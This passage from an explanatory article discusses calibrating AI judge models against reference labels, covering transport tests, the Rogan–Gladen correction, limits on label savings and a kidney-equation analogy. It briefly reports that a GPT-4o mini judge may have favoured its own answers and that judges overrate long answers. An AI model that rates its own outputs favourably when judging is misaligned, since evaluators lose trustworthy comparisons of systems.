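| Deliberately unhelpful | 56.0% | −28.0 points | 84.0% |

The calibrated judge rated GPT-4o mini as highly as the base system, although GPT-4o mini was 6.5 points worse. Landesberg and Narayan suggest that the judge, which was also GPT-4o mini, favoured its own answers.

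Self-preference could explain these errors, but so could a judge that can't tell working code from broken code. After calibration on the base system, such a judge would give every system a pass rate of 87.4%. That would match the observed error for GPT-4o mini exactly and produce an error of −31.4 points for the unhelpful system, close to the observed −28.0. Landesberg and Narayan report that, on code, the kind of judge used here separates right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance. The two systems that passed the test had almost the same pass rate as the base system, so they would have passed even with a useless judge.

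A calibration can therefore carry over well between similar systems without helping to compare them. The test needs to include systems whose reference scores clearly differ. If the calibrated judge reproduces that difference, this is much better evidence that it can compare systems than agreement with the reference on systems that are nearly equal.

Small samples make the test easier to pass. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per system. In Sood's sample, GPT-5's scores had an SD of 0.227 and a correlation of 0.39 with the judge's, so predicting them from the judge's scores leaves errors with an SD of about 0.21. With 50 labels from each of two systems, the margin of error on the difference between their offsets is about 0.08, and with 200 it is about 0.04. Two versions of a chatbot could easily differ by less than that, so both could pass and still be in the wrong order.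 Clinical chemists' test for reference materials is safer, because a study can't pass it just by being small and imprecise.

Landesberg and Narayan say that evaluators who only want a ranking can postpone the transport test, but that a calibration error that differs between systems can reverse the ranking. The later guide to their software, *CJE*, is more cautious and recommends at least 20 random labels for every system in a comparison. If a system has none, the software warns that that system's calibration is borrowed and that the true difference could have either sign.

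### Correcting in the other direction

Another kind of correction avoids the pull towards the first group's average. It estimates how the proxy behaves at each reference value, instead of predicting the reference from the proxy. For a judge that marks answers right or wrong, this means estimating its *sensitivity* (the share of right answers it marks right) and its *specificity* (the share of wrong answers it marks wrong). A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 then gives the true share of right answers:

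$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{judge's share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If the judge's sensitivity is 0.8, its specificity is 0.7 and it marks 55% of the answers right, the true share of right answers is 0.25/0.5, or 50%.

Landesberg and Narayan compared the Rogan–Gladen formula with their own method on 9,999 pairs of Arena answers, where one answer in each pair won about half the time. When they changed the labelled sample so that this answer won 30% of the time, their method underestimated its win rate by 14 points, and when they raised the share to 70%, their method overestimated it by 14 points. The formula's average error stayed below 1 point throughout.

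When the labelled sample had the same mix as the rest, the formula's confidence intervals were nine times as wide. Its denominator is small for a weak judge, so small errors in the sensitivity and specificity become large errors in the result. The formula also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for every system, so it would not remove a preference for one system's style, which only labels from each system can do.

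Sood proposes calibrating comparisons instead of scores. For each prompt, the calibration converts the difference between the judge's scores for two systems' answers into the probability that the reference would prefer the first answer. Averaging these probabilities over prompts estimates how often the first system beats the second. This suits a judge that gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of the base system's answers, because small gaps between such scores mean little. However, the method doesn't remove an offset in the judge's scores that is specific to one system.

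### Limits on what a judge can save

The 14-fold saving in *Causal Judge Evaluation* depends on using one system's labels to evaluate the others. With 5% of the base system's answers labelled, the method uses about 250 labels, none from the other four systems. If an evaluator wanted labels from every system, a judge with a correlation of 0.39 would reduce the number needed by only about 15%.

Halving the gap between two systems quadruples the number of labels needed to tell them apart. Suppose two systems differ by 0.02 on GPT-5's scale, their scores vary as much as those in Sood's sample, and different prompts are labelled for each system. An expected *z* of 1.96 then takes about 840 labels per system with the judge and 990 without it. Labelling the same prompts for both systems would probably reduce both numbers, and a calibration that used length might save a few more labels.

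There is also a limit on how many labels a judge can save when it is no more accurate than the system it judges. If a system answers 90% of questions correctly, and the judge is right about 90% of those answers, the judge is most useful when it catches every wrong answer and its only mistakes are rejections of correct ones. Its squared correlation with the truth is then 0.44, so an evaluator still needs 56% of the labels it would need without the judge. If the system and the judge both improved to 99%, the evaluator would still need 51%.

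Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in general that when the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of reference labels needed by more than half. Evaluators of the strongest systems face this limit because they have no stronger model to use as a judge. The limit applies to methods that guarantee an unbiased estimate. Reusing a calibration from another setting can reduce the number further, but only by assuming that the calibration still holds in the new setting.

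### Wrong and outdated references

Correcting a judge towards GPT-5 replaces the judge's offsets with GPT-5's. If both overrate long answers by the same amount, GPT-5's labels show no error and the correction leaves the bias in place. That could easily happen here, because both models come from OpenAI and used the same instructions. *Causal Judge Evaluation* therefore shows that a small set of GPT-5 scores can stand in for a large one, but not that people would choose the same order. It acknowledges this, describing the work as "a model-reference study, not human validation".

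The guide also reports a test against the majority judgment of doctors, using 29,511 records of whether a health answer met a criterion. GPT-4o mini was overconfident by 24.5 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 13.0. With 5% of the labels, the calibrated estimates came within about 2 points of the full result. The test replayed existing data once and estimated an overall rate, so it is evidence that calibration can correct a level against a human reference, but not that it can correct a ranking.

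Calibrations also go out of date, for example when a company updates the judge or a new version of a system writes in a different style. In advanced colorectal cancer, progression-free survival became a much weaker surrogate once doctors had more drugs to give after progression. Landesberg and Narayan recommend repeating the transport test on fresh labels from time to time, which adds to the cost of using a judge for years.

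### Correction by race in kidney tests

Doctors have long corrected proxy measures by group. They assess kidney function by how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring this directly requires injecting a substance and tracking how fast the body clears it, so doctors usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product mostly from muscle. In the studies behind the older equations, Black participants had higher measured kidney function than other participants with the same creatinine level, age and sex. A widely used equation from 2009 therefore multiplied Black patients' results by about 1.16.

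This correction for an offset was based on reference measurements, but doctors used it to treat individuals. An estimate of 18 became 21, and in the United States a patient generally needs a result of 20 or below to start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant. A Black patient whose creatinine was not unusual for their kidney function could lose time on the list because of a group average. Critics also objected that race is a social category and a poor proxy for the biological or other differences that affect creatinine, and that the equation could not be sensibly applied to people of mixed ancestry.

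In 2021, researchers published a new equation that omits race, and a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended it. The offsets still differ between groups. On average, the new equation slightly underestimates kidney function in Black patients and slightly overestimates it in others. An epidemiologist using it to compare the two groups' average kidney function would need to correct for this, though a doctor should not apply the same correction to a patient.

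The task force also recommended wider use of cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Equations that combine the two are more accurate and have smaller differences between the groups. Measuring something closer to the cause of the error improves estimates for individuals as well as group averages, while a correction by group label can't reliably do both. Adding answer length to a judge's calibration works similarly, because it adjusts each answer's score for a feature the judge overrates, whichever system wrote the answer.

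Most objections to correcting by race don't apply to AI systems. An evaluator knows which system wrote an answer, and usually wants to compare averages rather than decide what happens to one answer. But a system's average offset can still be wrong for some kinds of question. If a judge overrates a chatbot by 5 points on casual questions and underrates it by 5 on medical ones, the average offset over equal numbers of each is zero, and a hospital that relied on the corrected score would underestimate the chatbot's medical answers. The hospital would need labels for each candidate system's answers to medical questions.
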